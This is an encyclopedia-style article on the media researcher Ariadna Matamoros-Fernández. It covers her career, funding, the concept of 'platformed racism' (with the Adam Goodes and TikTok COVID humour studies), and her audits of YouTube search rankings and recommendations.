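# Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández: career and research on racism, algorithms and harm on digital platforms

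## Education, academic posts, grants and collaborators

Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández is a digital media researcher who studies racism, harmful humour and the effects of algorithms on social media. She took her doctorate at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, then taught there before moving to University College Dublin (UCD). She became an associate professor in UCD's School of Information and Communication Studies in January 2025, according to QUT's *Assoc Prof Ariadna Matamoros Fernandez*. She is still an adjunct at QUT and an affiliate of the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which the Australian Research Council funds. She is best known for her concept of "platformed racism", which is racism produced by a platform's design, business model and rules together with the habits of its users.

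In this field, a platform is an online service such as YouTube or TikTok that hosts what its users post, ranks it and sets rules for it. A recommender system is the software that does the ranking, selecting and ordering the items a user sees next. Content moderation covers the rules and processes a platform uses to remove, label, demote or leave up what people post. Researchers also study affordances, the actions that a platform's design makes possible or easy. TikTok, for instance, lets users film a new video over the sound from someone else's, so a joke can spread through thousands of versions made by people who never met its first author.

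### Education and posts

Matamoros-Fernández trained first in journalism, at the Autonomous University of Barcelona. She then took a master's degree in new media and digital culture at the University of Amsterdam, where she studied with the Digital Methods Initiative. Digital methods researchers study society through data and features native to online platforms, such as links, search rankings and reaction buttons. To study online hostility, for example, they collect the posts themselves, along with traces of how the platform ordered them and how other users responded, whereas a survey researcher might ask people what they have seen. This captures behaviour that people may not remember or admit, but it depends on what each platform lets outsiders collect.

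Two of her articles came out in 2016, before she had finished her doctorate. She and Jean Burgess of QUT followed one week of #gamergate, a bitter dispute over women and video games, across Twitter, YouTube and Tumblr. She and Anat Ben-David monitored the Facebook pages of extreme-right parties in Spain for hate speech and less open forms of discrimination.

QUT awarded her a PhD in digital media in 2018 for a thesis on how user practices combine with platform design and governance to reproduce structural inequality. She rose to senior lecturer in QUT's School of Communication and ran undergraduate units on social media and a postgraduate unit called The Power of Platforms. QUT's page *Dr Ariadna Matamoros Fernandez* now lists her as an adjunct senior lecturer, though its biography still describes the posts she held before she left. In Dublin she teaches two postgraduate modules, one of them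 with Paraic Kerrigan, according to the UCD Centre for Digital Policy.

While at QUT she was also a chief investigator at its Digital Media Research Centre (DMRC), which studies how digital media and the companies behind them affect public life. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, a DMRC team traced how conspiracy theories, including the false story that the coronavirus was a bioweapon, spread from one platform to another, as the centre's *'Like a Virus'* describes. Her projects on humour belong to two of the centre's research groups, Digital Platform Power and Digital Policy Solutions.

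ADM+S is a national centre where researchers from several universities study automated decision-making, the use of software to make or shape decisions about people. Its remit includes recommender systems because they select what each user sees. Matamoros-Fernández was an associate investigator there. In an Australian centre of this kind, chief investigators are formally responsible for the research programme, while associate investigators contribute to particular projects. Since moving to Ireland, she has been an affiliate, a looser connection that still lets her work on the centre's projects.

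### Grants

Her main personal award is a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), an Australian Research Council fellowship that pays a researcher to run a single project. The Australian Research Council (2022) approved A$400,000 for "Taking humour seriously for online safety", project DE230101558, spread over four financial years: A$65,000, A$130,000, A$135,000 and A$70,000. UCD dates the fellowship to the calendar years 2023 to 2025, which is consistent with the smaller sums in the first and last financial years, because Australian financial years run from July to June. QUT Digital Media Research Centre's *Taking Humour Seriously for Online Safety* lists 2023–2026.

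The scheme is national and competitive. The council funded 200 projects in that round with A$85 million, according to UNSW, or an average of A$425,000 each. Eight of the awards went to QUT, and hers was the smallest by a small margin. In *Dr Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández receives Discovery Early Career Research Award 2023*, Dela Cruz (2022) reported that Matamoros-Fernández called the grant a collective effort and thanked Burgess and the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor, along with the DMRC and ADM+S.

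The project dealt with humour that harms women in Australia. Jokes are hard to moderate because their meaning depends heavily on context. According to the council's national interest statement, this is one reason global platforms struggle to handle them alone. The plan was to combine sociocultural theory, analysis of social media data and interviews, and to ask users, community leaders and people from industry how well existing rules worked. The project aimed to produce moderation principles that would reduce harm without restricting healthy expression. A related project at the QUT Digital Media Research Centre covers lawful humour aimed at other marginalised groups, as well as platforms' mistaken removal of harmless or critical jokes.

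Her second grant from the Australian Research Council is for "Australian Experiences of Algorithmic Culture on TikTok" (DP240102939), a shared project led by Patrik Wikström of QUT. It is a Discovery Project, the council's standard grant for a research team. The council's *Minister's Approval for Discovery Projects for Funding Commencing in 2024* (2023) lists funding of A$263,104 and international collaboration with the Netherlands. The project was due to run from January 2024 to December 2026, but a variation in May 2024 moved the term to June 2024 through May 2027, according to the council's *Australian Experiences of Algorithmic Culture on TikTok* (2023).

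TikTok's feed differs from one user to the next, so the TikTok team cannot learn what Australians see from a single researcher's screen. The team has taken two approaches to this problem. In one, *In Search of a TikTok Baseline*, Wikstrom, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for what the feed has in common when TikTok knows as little as possible about the viewer. They sampled the generic "For You" page four times a day from several Australian locations between May and July 2024, collecting data on 5,100 different videos, and built a tool on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model to analyse the videos' content. Matamoros-Fernández is one of the paper's seven authors, who come from QUT, the University of Sydney and UCD.

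The project uses data donation, in which volunteers hand over records of their own use of a platform, to study what happens once the system has learned a person's tastes, which a nearly anonymous feed cannot show. The public part opened in April 2025, shortly before an Australian federal election. In return, volunteers could see a "personality profile" reflecting how TikTok's algorithm might characterise them, according to ADM+S's *What's your TikTok personality profile?* (2025). The researchers are studying what TikTok recommends to Australians, how people interpret the algorithm, and how creators adjust their videos to stay visible. Because volunteers choose to take part, the donated data may overrepresent people already curious about algorithms, a weakness the baseline study does not have. Matamoros-Fernández also co-supervises Michelle Gay Nidoy's doctoral project in the same area, which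 combines donated data with in-depth interviews.

Some of her funding has come from Facebook, now Meta, whose moderation she studies. In November 2019 the company invited proposals on the governance of online content while it was setting up its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews difficult moderation decisions. It received more than 140 submissions from 33 countries, and its staff picked the 11 winners listed in Meta Research's *Announcing the winners of the Content Governance request for proposals* (2020). Matamoros-Fernández won with "Using positionality to assess humor and power on social media". Positionality is a person's place in relations of power such as race and gender, and with a joke it matters who is telling it about whom. She held the grant with Amy Johnson, although Facebook's list gives only principal investigators. Another winner was Joanne Gray, then also at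 QUT, who later studied YouTube and TikTok with her.

Facebook has not published the size of each award. Facebook Research's *Content Governance request for proposals* offered US$50,000 to US$100,000 for up to 12 months of work, which the company paid to the university as an unrestricted gift. It encouraged winners to publish their findings openly. Those terms leave researchers considerable freedom, but Facebook still decided which questions to fund. She had published critical work on the company before the award, in the 2017 article that introduced platformed racism, which covers Facebook among other platforms.

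UCD also names the Volkswagen Foundation among her funders but gives no sum or project title. It groups the foundation with Meta as industry funding, which is a little misleading because the foundation is a non-profit research funder independent of the carmaker.

### Collaborators and joint work

Matamoros-Fernández publishes mostly with others, and her collaborators differ largely by subject. She has studied YouTube with Bernhard Rieder and Òscar Coromina since 2018, first how the site ranks search results and then its overall structure. Erik Borra joined them for a 2023 study of the links that YouTubers use to earn a living. In a separate 2021 study, she examined YouTube's recommendations with the QUT group of Burgess, Suzor, Gray and Louisa Bartolo.

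Bartolo has been her most regular collaborator on online harm. The two wrote an essay on the term "online harms" for Yale Law School and, with Luke Troynar, *Humour as an online safety issue* (2023), which deals with moderation policy. During the first months of the pandemic, some people shared YouTube videos on Twitter so repetitively that they looked like automated accounts. In *Acting like a bot as a defiance of platform power* (2024), Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Betsy Alpert treat YouTubers' bot-like conduct as a challenge to the platforms' power to decide what counts as authentic. More recently, Matamoros-Fernández has worked with Nadia Jude on Community Notes, the system in which volunteers on X write and rate notes that add context to posts.

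Matamoros-Fernández wrote a 2021 review of research on racism and hate speech on social media with Johan Farkas, and worked with Wikström and Aleesha Rodriguez on racist humour on TikTok during the pandemic. In 2020 she co-wrote a set of research agendas on content moderation with Tarleton Gillespie, Sarah Roberts and six other scholars, with upcoming policy debates in mind.

The use of technology in domestic violence was a widely shared interest at QUT. *Technology facilitated coercive control* (*Feminist Media Studies*, 2018) is by Molly Dragiewicz, Burgess, Matamoros-Fernández, Michael Salter, Suzor, Delanie Woodlock and Bridget Harris. Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour by which one partner dominates another, often without constant physical violence. Phones and online accounts let an abuser track a partner's location, read private messages or publish intimate images from a distance,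 even after the relationship ends. The article describes platforms as having competing roles, because abusers use them but the companies also write the rules and build the reporting tools that could restrain the abuse. It mainly sets out a research agenda rather than reporting new measurements, so it is more useful for framing the problem than for estimating how common the abuse is.

Her book came out of a longer collaboration with Amelia Johns and Emma Baulch. The three first edited a special issue of the journal *First Monday* to mark ten years of WhatsApp. Its seven papers look at places outside the English-speaking world where the app had become part of everyday life, including Brazil, Mexico, Malaysia and Spain (Baulch, Matamoros-Fernández and Johns, 2020, *Introduction*). Her own contribution dealt with a racist meme that circulated on the app.

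Johns, Matamoros-Fernández and Baulch (2024) extend this into a history of the company and its product in *WhatsApp*, published by Polity. WhatsApp began in 2009 as a plain messaging service and during the 2010s became many people's default way to communicate, particularly in the Global South. They argue that it changed again after Meta bought it in 2014 and is now a global communication platform through which people also do business. This claim needs some defending because WhatsApp has no public feed like TikTok's, and end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only sender and recipient can read it, prevents the company from moderating private chats the way YouTube moderates videos. Encryption also keeps researchers out, which makes the app hard to study with digital methods.

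Matamoros-Fernández is also preparing an edited collection, *Platforms and Society*, with QUT colleagues. Both UCD and ADM+S's *Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández* list it as under review with the publisher De Gruyter.

### Professional service and advice

In 2023, members of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an international, interdisciplinary academic society, elected Matamoros-Fernández to its executive committee. She took one of three open seats, alongside Sophie Bishop and Job Mwaura, for a two-year term that began that October (Nickels, 2023, *Dr Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández elected member of the AoIR executive committee*).

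She has also advised two companies, Meta and YouTube's owner Google, and two regulators that oversee online safety, Australia's eSafety Commissioner and Britain's Ofcom. The UCD Centre for Digital Policy lists all four without saying when she advised them or on what, so no particular rule or policy can be traced to her advice.

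## Platformed racism: how design, rules and users combine

Platformed racism is racism that a platform and its users produce together. In *Platformed racism*, Matamoros-Fernández (2017) used the term in two senses. The first concerns speech. Platforms can amplify racist talk by spreading it to more people and, in a stronger claim, can manufacture it by helping to create racist material that nobody would have made without them. The second concerns governance, because a company's rules and the way it applies them can either reproduce social inequality or address it. Matamoros-Fernández used both senses to challenge the companies' view of themselves as neutral hosts, which makes racism on their sites look like a problem of bad users alone.

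### Origins in two earlier studies

Her 2016 article with Anat Ben-David already contained most of the idea. It covered the official Facebook pages of seven Spanish extreme-right parties between 2009 and 2013. The parties mostly hinted at discrimination in their posts, and their followers turned the hints into open hate speech in the comments, although Facebook officially banned it. Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández argued that users' motives could not fully explain the hate speech, because Facebook's policy and features also shaped what people wrote and what stayed up.

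The #gamergate study with Jean Burgess, also from 2016, supplied the method of issue mapping, in which a researcher picks a public controversy and traces who takes part, what they argue about, and which images, links and videos they share. Doing this on several platforms shows how the same dispute changes from site to site.

Matamoros-Fernández first presented the concept of platformed racism at a conference of internet researchers in Berlin in October 2016. In *Platform values*, Leurs and Zimmer (2017) included her article on the concept among eight they selected from the meeting. They grouped these articles around the idea that a platform's values come partly from above, for example through profit-driven algorithms, and partly from users, who both sustain and subvert them.

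### The Adam Goodes case

Adam Goodes is an Indigenous Australian who played Australian rules football for the Sydney Swans. In May 2013 a 13-year-old Collingwood supporter called him an "ape" during a match, and security officers removed her from the ground. Goodes said publicly that he did not blame the girl, who had learned such language from the people around her. Conservative commentators accused him of overreacting, and crowds regularly booed him from then on, according to the National Museum of Australia. The hostility grew in 2015, after he celebrated a goal with an Indigenous war dance. That July his teammate Lewis Jetta responded to a booing crowd in Perth by pretending to throw a spear. Goodes took leave and retired at the end of the season. The Australian Football League (AFL) apologised to him in 2019.

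Australians disagreed about what the booing meant. Pearson (2015), in *Booing Adam Goodes isn’t racist*, rejected the charge of racism altogether. The Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian charity that monitors online abuse, accepted that racism did not inspire all of the booing, but thought the booing gave licence to people who were attacking Goodes. It also found that many Facebook pages about him had filled with plainly racist comments and memes, the pictures and clips that people copy and alter. A person can therefore doubt that most of the booing was racist and still accept that the memes were.

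Matamoros-Fernández mapped the controversy on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, and her doctoral thesis covers the same case. She found that users disguised racist abuse as humour and amplified it, while the platforms' features and algorithms helped both open and veiled hate speech circulate. She also found that the way the platforms edited content hid the scale and type of the abuse. Software, written policies, moderators and the users who choose what to share all play a part in editing on these sites, so it is hard to assign responsibility to any one of them.

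She deliberately based these findings on a single dispute in one country because she holds that platformed racism differs by nation and by platform. Issue mapping is good for tracing how a joke or an image spreads, but it cannot provide an estimate of how much less abuse Goodes would have received on platforms with a different design.

### What each part contributes

Design determines which actions take the least effort. In 2016 Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face, to its Like button. In 2018 Matamoros-Fernández published a study of how people in Belgium used these reactions and other emoji in racist discourse. By clicking the angry face once, a person can join in hostility towards a group without writing anything that a moderator could remove.

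The argument about platforms' business model has the least direct evidence. Platforms earn money by selling users' attention to advertisers, and a racist post can hold attention whether people share it in approval or in disgust. This gives companies a motive to tolerate such posts, but doesn't prove that they acted on it. Advertising can also give them a reason not to tolerate racist posts. In the first half of 2017, big brands boycotted Facebook and Google after finding their advertisements alongside racist and extremist material.

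A platform's policies determine what it treats as racism. Facebook once made an exception for "controversial humour", which protected pages of memes mocking Aboriginal people. It later dropped the exception, at least for Australia, and blocked the pages for users there, according to the Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Aboriginal Memes on Facebook*. Similar material kept returning, including a page aimed at Goodes in 2015.

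Rules can also cause problems by treating every group alike. Some platforms have handled "whiteface" parodies the same way as blackface, in which white performers darken their faces to caricature Black people. Matamoros-Fernández objects that only blackface has a history of racist violence behind it. People who think rules should ignore identity will disagree, and data from the platforms can't settle that dispute.

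Another difficulty is where companies draw the line between hate speech and ordinary talk about race. Platforms say they do not want organised extremist groups and take down their accounts, according to MeCCSA's *Organised and ‘Ambient’ Racism and Racial Toxicity in Digital Platforms*. In *Organised and Ambient Digital Racism*, Eugenia Siapera (2019) studied the online reaction to a fatal stabbing in a small Irish town, which organised Twitter accounts tried to connect to terrorism. She compared those accounts' tweets with the public's comments on news coverage and argued against this distinction. If she is right, a platform can fully enforce its policy and still leave up much of the racism.

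Enforcement can fail even when the rule is adequate. In 2016 an AFL memes page on Facebook posted a picture of Goodes beside Harambe, a gorilla that zoo staff had shot that week. Users reported it, but Facebook replied that the image did not violate its community standards, according to NITV News' *AFL prompts Facebook to remove Adam Goodes gorilla meme*. Facebook took the picture down after the league complained. Neither the image nor the standards had changed, which suggests that the league's standing made the difference.

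Enforcement can also help. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Update on AFL Memes* recorded that Facebook closed a page with almost 200,000 fans after the institute complained about its content. The same people were still running another page, but it had only 21,923 fans, about a ninth as many. This is a small example of governance addressing racism, which is also part of the definition of platformed racism.

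User habits are the last part of platformed racism, and they matter most where the company does little to sort what people see. In 2020 Matamoros-Fernández wrote about "El Negro de WhatsApp", a sexualised picture of a Black man that people sent one another as a prank. She treated it as digital blackface, in which people who are not Black use Black people's images, voices or culture for fun. WhatsApp has no public feed, so the picture's spread from chat to chat can't be attributed to an algorithm. The app made forwarding easy, and users forwarded the picture because they found it funny.

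### Racist humour and sound on TikTok

The most detailed test of the idea is *Humor That Harms?* (Matamoros-Fernández, Rodriguez and Wikström, 2022), which examines whether TikTok jokes about COVID-19 in the first months of the pandemic spread racist stereotypes, particularly of Asian people, and what part sound played. The researchers built a scraper, a program that automatically collects material from web pages, and ran it on TikTok's #coronavirus page between January and June 2020. The scraper never logged in, so TikTok could not select videos based on a personal viewing history. Browser language and location still affected the selection, and the team wanted videos that people in Australia were likely to see.

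The scraper collected 6,544 videos. The team kept the 1,286 that also carried a relevant hashtag, such as #asian, #china, #wuhan, #funny or #australia. They then removed 305 videos in languages other than English, 90 that their owners had made private and 252 that were no longer available. They coded the remaining 639 by hand and found racist stereotyping in 93, or about one in seven.

This proportion does not measure how racist TikTok was. The team chose hashtags likely to turn up the material they were looking for, which would tend to raise the figure. But more than a quarter of the 1,286 videos were no longer public when the team coded the sample, including any racist ones that TikTok or their creators had taken down. The team describe the original 6,544 videos as a random selection of what Australians were likely to see. This overstates how random it was, because TikTok's software chose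 which videos to serve.

Many of the jokes drew on the "yellow peril", an old racist idea of Asian people as a threat to the West. Others were parodies in which people imitated a racial group. The examples below are from the study, with the number of likes each video had received.

| Type of stereotyping | Example | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| Asian people as carriers of the virus | Pupils flee down a school corridor after a clip of a person from China sneezing | 52,000 |
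| Goods from China as contaminated | A person carries a parcel to the sink with a kitchen utensil and sets it on fire | 34,000 |
| Blame for Chinese eating habits | A woman with an Australian accent films a bat and tells Australians not to eat them | 40,000 |
| Yellowface, the imitation of Asian people by others | A white man bows with his hands together, then pretends that a black sock is a bat and eats it | 18,600 |
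| Digital blackface combined with anti-Chinese humour | A baby bat licks a hand, then the video cuts to a remix of the rapper Cardi B saying "coronavirus" | 368,000 |

Some creators adapted these jokes to local settings. One man used a green screen to place himself on a Sydney train passing through Strathfield, a suburb with a large Chinese population, and acted out the passengers starting to cough. A few videos used an openly racist nickname for the virus, and one of them had 425,000 likes.

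The study's main contribution is its account of sound. TikTok's "Use This Sound" feature lets people reuse the audio of other people's videos and makes it easy to do so without crediting the source. To explain how a voice can carry a stereotype, the team borrowed the sound scholar Jennifer Stoever's term "sonic color line", which adapts W. E. B. Du Bois's "color line", the division between white people and others in the United States. Stoever's term refers to the boundary people draw when they learn to hear certain accents, tones and voices as belonging to a race, and often as funny or unruly, while hearing white speech as having no particular sound.

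One Asian creator in the sample had made three videos in a loud, exaggerated accent and broken English. When the team clicked through to see who had reused his audio, they found many people who were not Asian, often white teenagers and children, lip-syncing to it. Some pulled faces to complete the caricature. This is the study's best evidence that platforms manufacture racism. The creator was playing with a stereotype of his own group, but the audio feature let strangers use his voice to perform an Asian accent without imitating one themselves. White users can likewise lip-sync to a racial slur in a rap song without saying the word.

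Users can also joke about one group with a sound that stereotypes another. In a popular clip called "It's Corona Time", a man repeats the phrase in English with a Spanish accent. The linguistic anthropologist Jane Hill calls it "mock Spanish" when English speakers use such accents. She regards it as veiled racism because it makes the speaker seem easy-going while casting Spanish speakers as foreign and disorderly. TikTok users laid the clip over footage of Asian people they had secretly filmed at an airport, a doctor's office and a university. The team thought it would be a stretch to accuse these users of intending racial insult, but argued that harm does not depend on intent.

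TikTok's rules gave little guidance on any of this. The company prohibited degrading statements that mock an individual, a rule that does not obviously cover jokes about a whole people. It said it might make exceptions for satire but did not define satire. Facebook, by comparison, added blackface to its hate speech policy in 2020.

Some of the coding is debatable. In one video, a white creator jokes that the coronavirus has arrived in Australia after four months of bushfires, while lip-syncing to the rapper Saweetie saying "something fun, something for the summertime". The researchers treat the Black woman's voice as the real target of the joke, even if the creator did not intend it. Someone who hears only a well-known clip put to a new use would count fewer than 93 racist videos. The article gives no figure for how often separate coders agreed. The three researchers acknowledge that they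 are all white and have not experienced racism on social media, so they relied on earlier scholarship and on what people from racial minorities had told journalists.

The team argue that dehumanising jokes added to an older hostility and helped create conditions in which people attacked Asians during the pandemic. They do not claim that the videos directly caused violence. Their argument is plausible, but the study contains no data on attacks.

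### The research field and later uses

The concept is part of a wider argument about how scholars study racism online. In their 2021 review, *Racism, Hate Speech, and Social Media*, Matamoros-Fernández and Farkas examined 104 articles, starting where an earlier survey by Jessie Daniels had stopped in 2013. They found that researchers concentrated on few countries and platforms, seldom reflected on their own relation to what they studied, and made little use of critical race perspectives, which treat racism as part of how institutions and everyday life work as well as individual hatred. They called for more work on how users and platforms shape racism together. Platformed racism is a proposal for doing that, so the review is partly a case for Matamoros-Fernández's own approach.

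The TikTok study addresses some of these complaints. It examines a platform that scholars had barely studied and discusses the researchers' own position, but it covers only English-language videos.

The review also warned against relying on software alone to identify racism. A program that searches for slurs will miss a borrowed accent, and can make racism seem like only a matter of finding and deleting certain words. Giraud et al. (2025) took up this warning in *Learning from online hate speech and digital racism*, when reflecting on two projects about Islamophobia that had gathered 4,075,153 tweets, too many to read by hand. Large datasets can show how widely something spreads, but the TikTok team worked with a much smaller one so that they could read closely for meaning.

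Other scholars sometimes leave out part of the concept. In a review of earlier work, *Multidimensional racism classification during COVID-19* defines platformed racism as people's use of affordances to copy and extend offline inequality. This definition omits business models and governance, which puts the responsibility back on users. The term "digital racism" is broader. *Faces of exclusion* cites a definition of it as racist content that people produce and circulate online, which would cover a racist email as well as a trending video.

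English football offers a closer parallel to the Goodes case. *Dear Prime Minister, Mr Musk and Mr Zuckerberg!* (Hylton, Kilvington and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with the staff who run football clubs' social media accounts. It uses the concept of platformed racism to examine how racism online differs from racism in and around the grounds. The staff discussed what triggers racist posts, which partnerships clubs need to counter them, and what they want done. The title echoes an open letter that the anti-racism group Kick It Out sent to Rishi Sunak, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in November 2022. The study extends the concept beyond Australia and adds the experience of people who deal with the abuse as part of their job, although they cannot see how platforms rank the posts they receive.

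Amelia Johns, who co-wrote the WhatsApp book with Matamoros-Fernández, and Anthony McCosker argue that attention to racism on YouTube often hides the site's capacity to bring people together in open disagreement, from which solidarity can grow. Their examples include phone recordings of racist rants on public transport and a Māori flash mob haka, which they contrast with how broadcasters handled the 2013 slur against Goodes. Matamoros-Fernández's definition is compatible with this view because it allows that governance can reduce inequality, and the TikTok article says platforms should protect jokes that marginalised people aim at those with power over them. However, her case studies concentrate on abuse and give much less attention to when the same features help its targets.

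### Separating the platform from its users

The hardest question for the concept is how much of the racism would exist without the platforms. Anti-Asian stereotypes are far older than TikTok, and crowds booed Goodes in stadiums, where no algorithm was involved. Matamoros-Fernández can reply that she never set out to divide the blame between platforms and users, because users need the button and it does nothing until they press it. That is a reasonable description of how the racism comes about, but it is less useful to a regulator or company deciding whether changing the button would help.

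Asking users will not answer this question, because they see only their own feeds and have to guess at the cause of what they see. In *Algorithmic dynamics and youth resistance to racism on social media*, 54.4% of the young participants reported encountering discriminatory behaviour online, and they pointed, perhaps correctly, to algorithms as a reason that polarising content goes viral.

Studies that vary design, rules or users one at a time would give better evidence. Researchers could follow the same joke on two services, only one of which lets people reuse sound, and compare how many new versions appear. To isolate amplification, they could compare what a ranked feed and a purely chronological one show to similar accounts. They could also study policy changes. Facebook blocked the Aboriginal meme pages only in Australia, so the rule differed by country while the pages and the people behind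 them stayed the same. Researchers could estimate the rule's effect by counting how often Australians saw, shared and rebuilt such pages before and after the block, and comparing those counts with the figures for users elsewhere.

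## How YouTube ranks and recommends videos

In her work on YouTube, Matamoros-Fernández again argues that the platform and its users together shape what people see. She and her co-authors have mostly recorded what YouTube's software shows people day after day, and examined which kinds of video and channel benefit.

### Ranking cultures

Rieder, Matamoros-Fernández and Coromina (2018), in *From ranking algorithms to 'ranking cultures'*, argued that the platform, video creators and viewers together produce search results. Engineers write the software, but it learns from what viewers do. Creators then change their titles, tags and upload times to suit it, and viewers' responses to the new ranking supply the next round of data. The researchers call this process "ranking cultures".

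This is why the three researchers described the rankings over time and did not look for a single cause. A cause would also have been hard to find, because outsiders couldn't obtain data on watch time, which YouTube used to name as a factor in its rankings, or on which videos people chose after typing a particular query. The researchers doubted that seeing the source code would solve the problem, because the code doesn't contain the behaviour the system learns from.

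They chose seven controversial search terms, including "gamergate", "islam", "syria" and "trump", and collected the results every day for 44 days in June and July 2016. They used YouTube's API, which lets programs request data, and focused on the top 20 results. They measured day-to-day change with rank-biased distance, a score that runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. It compares the top result on each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, and each comparison has 80% of the weight of the one before. The first five results therefore account for 86% of the score.

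The average score was 0.02 for "islam australia" and 0.03 for "gamergate", so those results hardly changed. For "trump" it was 0.80, because new videos constantly replaced old ones. The article also reports 1,777 different videos in the top 20 for "trump" and 483 for "gamergate". That can't be right, because 20 results a day for 44 days give at most 880 videos. The counts probably come from the full lists of 300 that the team downloaded.

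View counts explained little about how videos ranked. The video that led the "islam australia" results for almost the whole period started with 204,577 views, while the one below it had 2.7 million. Many of the YouTubers who ranked highly were "niche entrepreneurs", who post often and build loyal audiences through strong opinions. After the Orlando nightclub shooting in June 2016, new videos by anti-Islam YouTubers rose to the top of the results for "islam". Joey Salads, a prankster, tagged a video about Islam with phrases such as "Orlando shooting", and it reached third place.

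The researchers suspected that rankings change most when creators publish many videos on a subject. For "islam", the correlation between daily change in rankings and the number of new videos was 0.756 over ten days. For "refugees", it was slightly negative but rose to 0.947 when they shifted the ranking data by a day. They offer plausible reasons for a delay, such as time zones, but the higher figure is weak evidence because it rests on six days of data and they chose the shift after seeing the first result.

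Established news organisations did poorly in several of the 2016 searches. Padilla, Coromina and Prado later followed four keywords for 60 days and found that public media made up only 3.7% of the channels in the results. Public media videos ranked no higher than others, but YouTube selected proportionally more of them.

### Platform observability

In *Towards platform observability* (2020), Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann of the Berlin Social Science Center developed the case for this kind of long observation. They argued that forcing companies to disclose their algorithms would explain less than politicians expect. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that users have labelled, and every word in a new message adds a little to its decision, so there is no single rule to read. YouTube's far larger system uses one model to pick hundreds of candidate videos and another to rank them, and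 draws on the activity of billions of users.

Platform observability means giving outsiders a way to watch what a platform does over time, because a one-off inspection soon goes out of date. Rieder and Hofmann also want this research to cover effects on society and to involve regulators, academics, journalists and civil society groups. Their standard is the public interest, which they borrow from media regulation and admit is vague.

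Outsiders can already get some data, but companies can end research agreements at will, websites can block scrapers, and YouTube's API leaves out personalised recommendations. Volunteers can fill part of this gap. Before Germany's 2017 election, a project recruited 4,500 people to install a browser plug-in that recorded what Google showed them when they searched for parties and candidates. Rieder and Hofmann want a legal framework for access, with privacy safeguards. The European Union has since moved in this direction with its Digital Services Act, which adds observability measures to more familiar disclosure rules, according to *Outside the Black Box*.

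### The "Up Next" study

YouTube's "up next" feature suggests what to watch after the current video and by default plays the first suggestion automatically. In 2019 the company announced that it had changed its recommendations to cover a wider range of topics, demote "borderline" videos that almost break its rules, and promote "authoritative voices". Little public data existed to check this claim. In *What's "Up Next"?*, Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues (2021) collected data for "coronavirus", "feminism" and "beauty". They expected YouTube to intervene most on "coronavirus", and chose "beauty" as a less political comparison.

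Every day from 7 March to 22 April 2020, a program requested 20 newly uploaded videos on each topic from YouTube's API. A scraper then collected the top five recommendations for each video and repeated this twice, each time starting from the videos just recommended. For each topic, this could produce 100 recommendations at the first step, 500 at the second and 2,500 at the third, for a maximum of 3,100 a day and 145,700 over the 47 days. Many videos appeared repeatedly. The collection ended when YouTube changed its API.

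The team charted the ten most recommended videos and channels for each day. At the first step, channels reappeared on later days much more often than individual videos.

| Search term | Videos recurring on more than one day | Channels recurring on more than one day | Most recommended channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus | 5.7% (16) | 49.4% (39) | NBC News |
| Feminism | 11.9% (17) | 23.8% (30) | TEDx Talks |
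| Beauty | 20% (17) | 31.4% (22) | 5-Minute Crafts |

The team concluded that YouTube varies the videos but gives certain channels a lasting boost. Channels would recur somewhat more often than videos anyway, because a busy news channel can return every day with a different video. The percentages are also based on only about 280 videos, if 16 videos are 5.7% of the total, so they seem to describe the daily charts and not everything the scraper collected.

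The coronavirus results support YouTube's claim to favour authoritative news. Large news channels dominated every step, and 14 or 15 of the top 20 channels were American. But the World Health Organization's channel was absent, even though it was active and YouTube had told creators on 2 April to rely on the organisation's information. An interview with Judy Mikovits, a discredited scientist who questioned the origin of COVID-19, was the sixth most recommended video at the first step.

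The results for the other two topics support the critics' complaint more. No self-described feminist channel reached the top 20 for "feminism" at any step. The first to appear, from South Korea, was 37th at the second step. Interviews with Jordan Peterson, a prominent critic of feminism, did well, as did Indian channels mocking the actress Neha Dhupia after her controversial comments on violence against women. For "beauty", the most recommended video at all three steps was a collection of cooking tricks from 5-Minute Crafts. Critics accuse the channel's publisher of gaming the algorithm.

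Both sides can therefore cite the same study. YouTube seems to have intervened heavily where it saw a public emergency and left other subjects to popularity, recency and creators' tactics. Even on the coronavirus, favouring trusted outlets is a crude way to promote accurate information, since it boosts a channel whether or not a particular video is accurate. Fox News, which earlier research had linked to COVID-19 misinformation, rose from 17th at the first step to 7th at the third. The study has no data from before 2019, so it can't show how much YouTube's changes altered these patterns.

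The scraper used no login or cookies, so it did not capture personalised recommendations, which matter most to people worried about radicalisation. It also used a single Australian internet address, which helps explain why *60 Minutes Australia* ranks so high for the coronavirus. Viewers elsewhere may see different results. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used automated browsers on computers inside Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language, to study how YouTube prioritises colonial content.

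YouTube did not define "authoritative", so the team used proxies that included a channel's subscriber numbers, its relevance and how often it posted. Subscriber numbers measure popularity better than trustworthiness. For example, John Oliver's comedy show rated as more authoritative on the pandemic than the World Health Organization by this measure because it had more subscribers.

### Do recommendations radicalise people?

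The 2020 data are now a historical record of what YouTube offered an anonymous visitor. They are only indirect evidence on the best-known charge against the site, made by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci in 2018, that its recommendations lead people down "rabbit holes" of ever more extreme videos. In a filter bubble, by contrast, a viewer keeps getting more of the same.

The recommendation chains for "feminism" led towards popular entertainment at least as much as towards provocation. Joe Rogan's podcast rose from 16th at the first step to second at the next two, but the most recommended video at the third step was a compilation of funny talent-show performances. TEDx talks on learning languages and losing weight were also in the top five.

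Huang and Yang (2024), in *Auditing Entertainment Traps on YouTube*, found a similar tendency toward entertainment in 1.7 million pairs of videos from 2019, each a starting video and its first recommendation. They calculated how often YouTube moved from one category to another, then used a Markov chain, a model in which each step depends only on the current one, to estimate where a viewer would end up. They estimated that the viewer was on average three times as likely to end up on entertainment as on news. Their data, too, exclude personal viewing histories.

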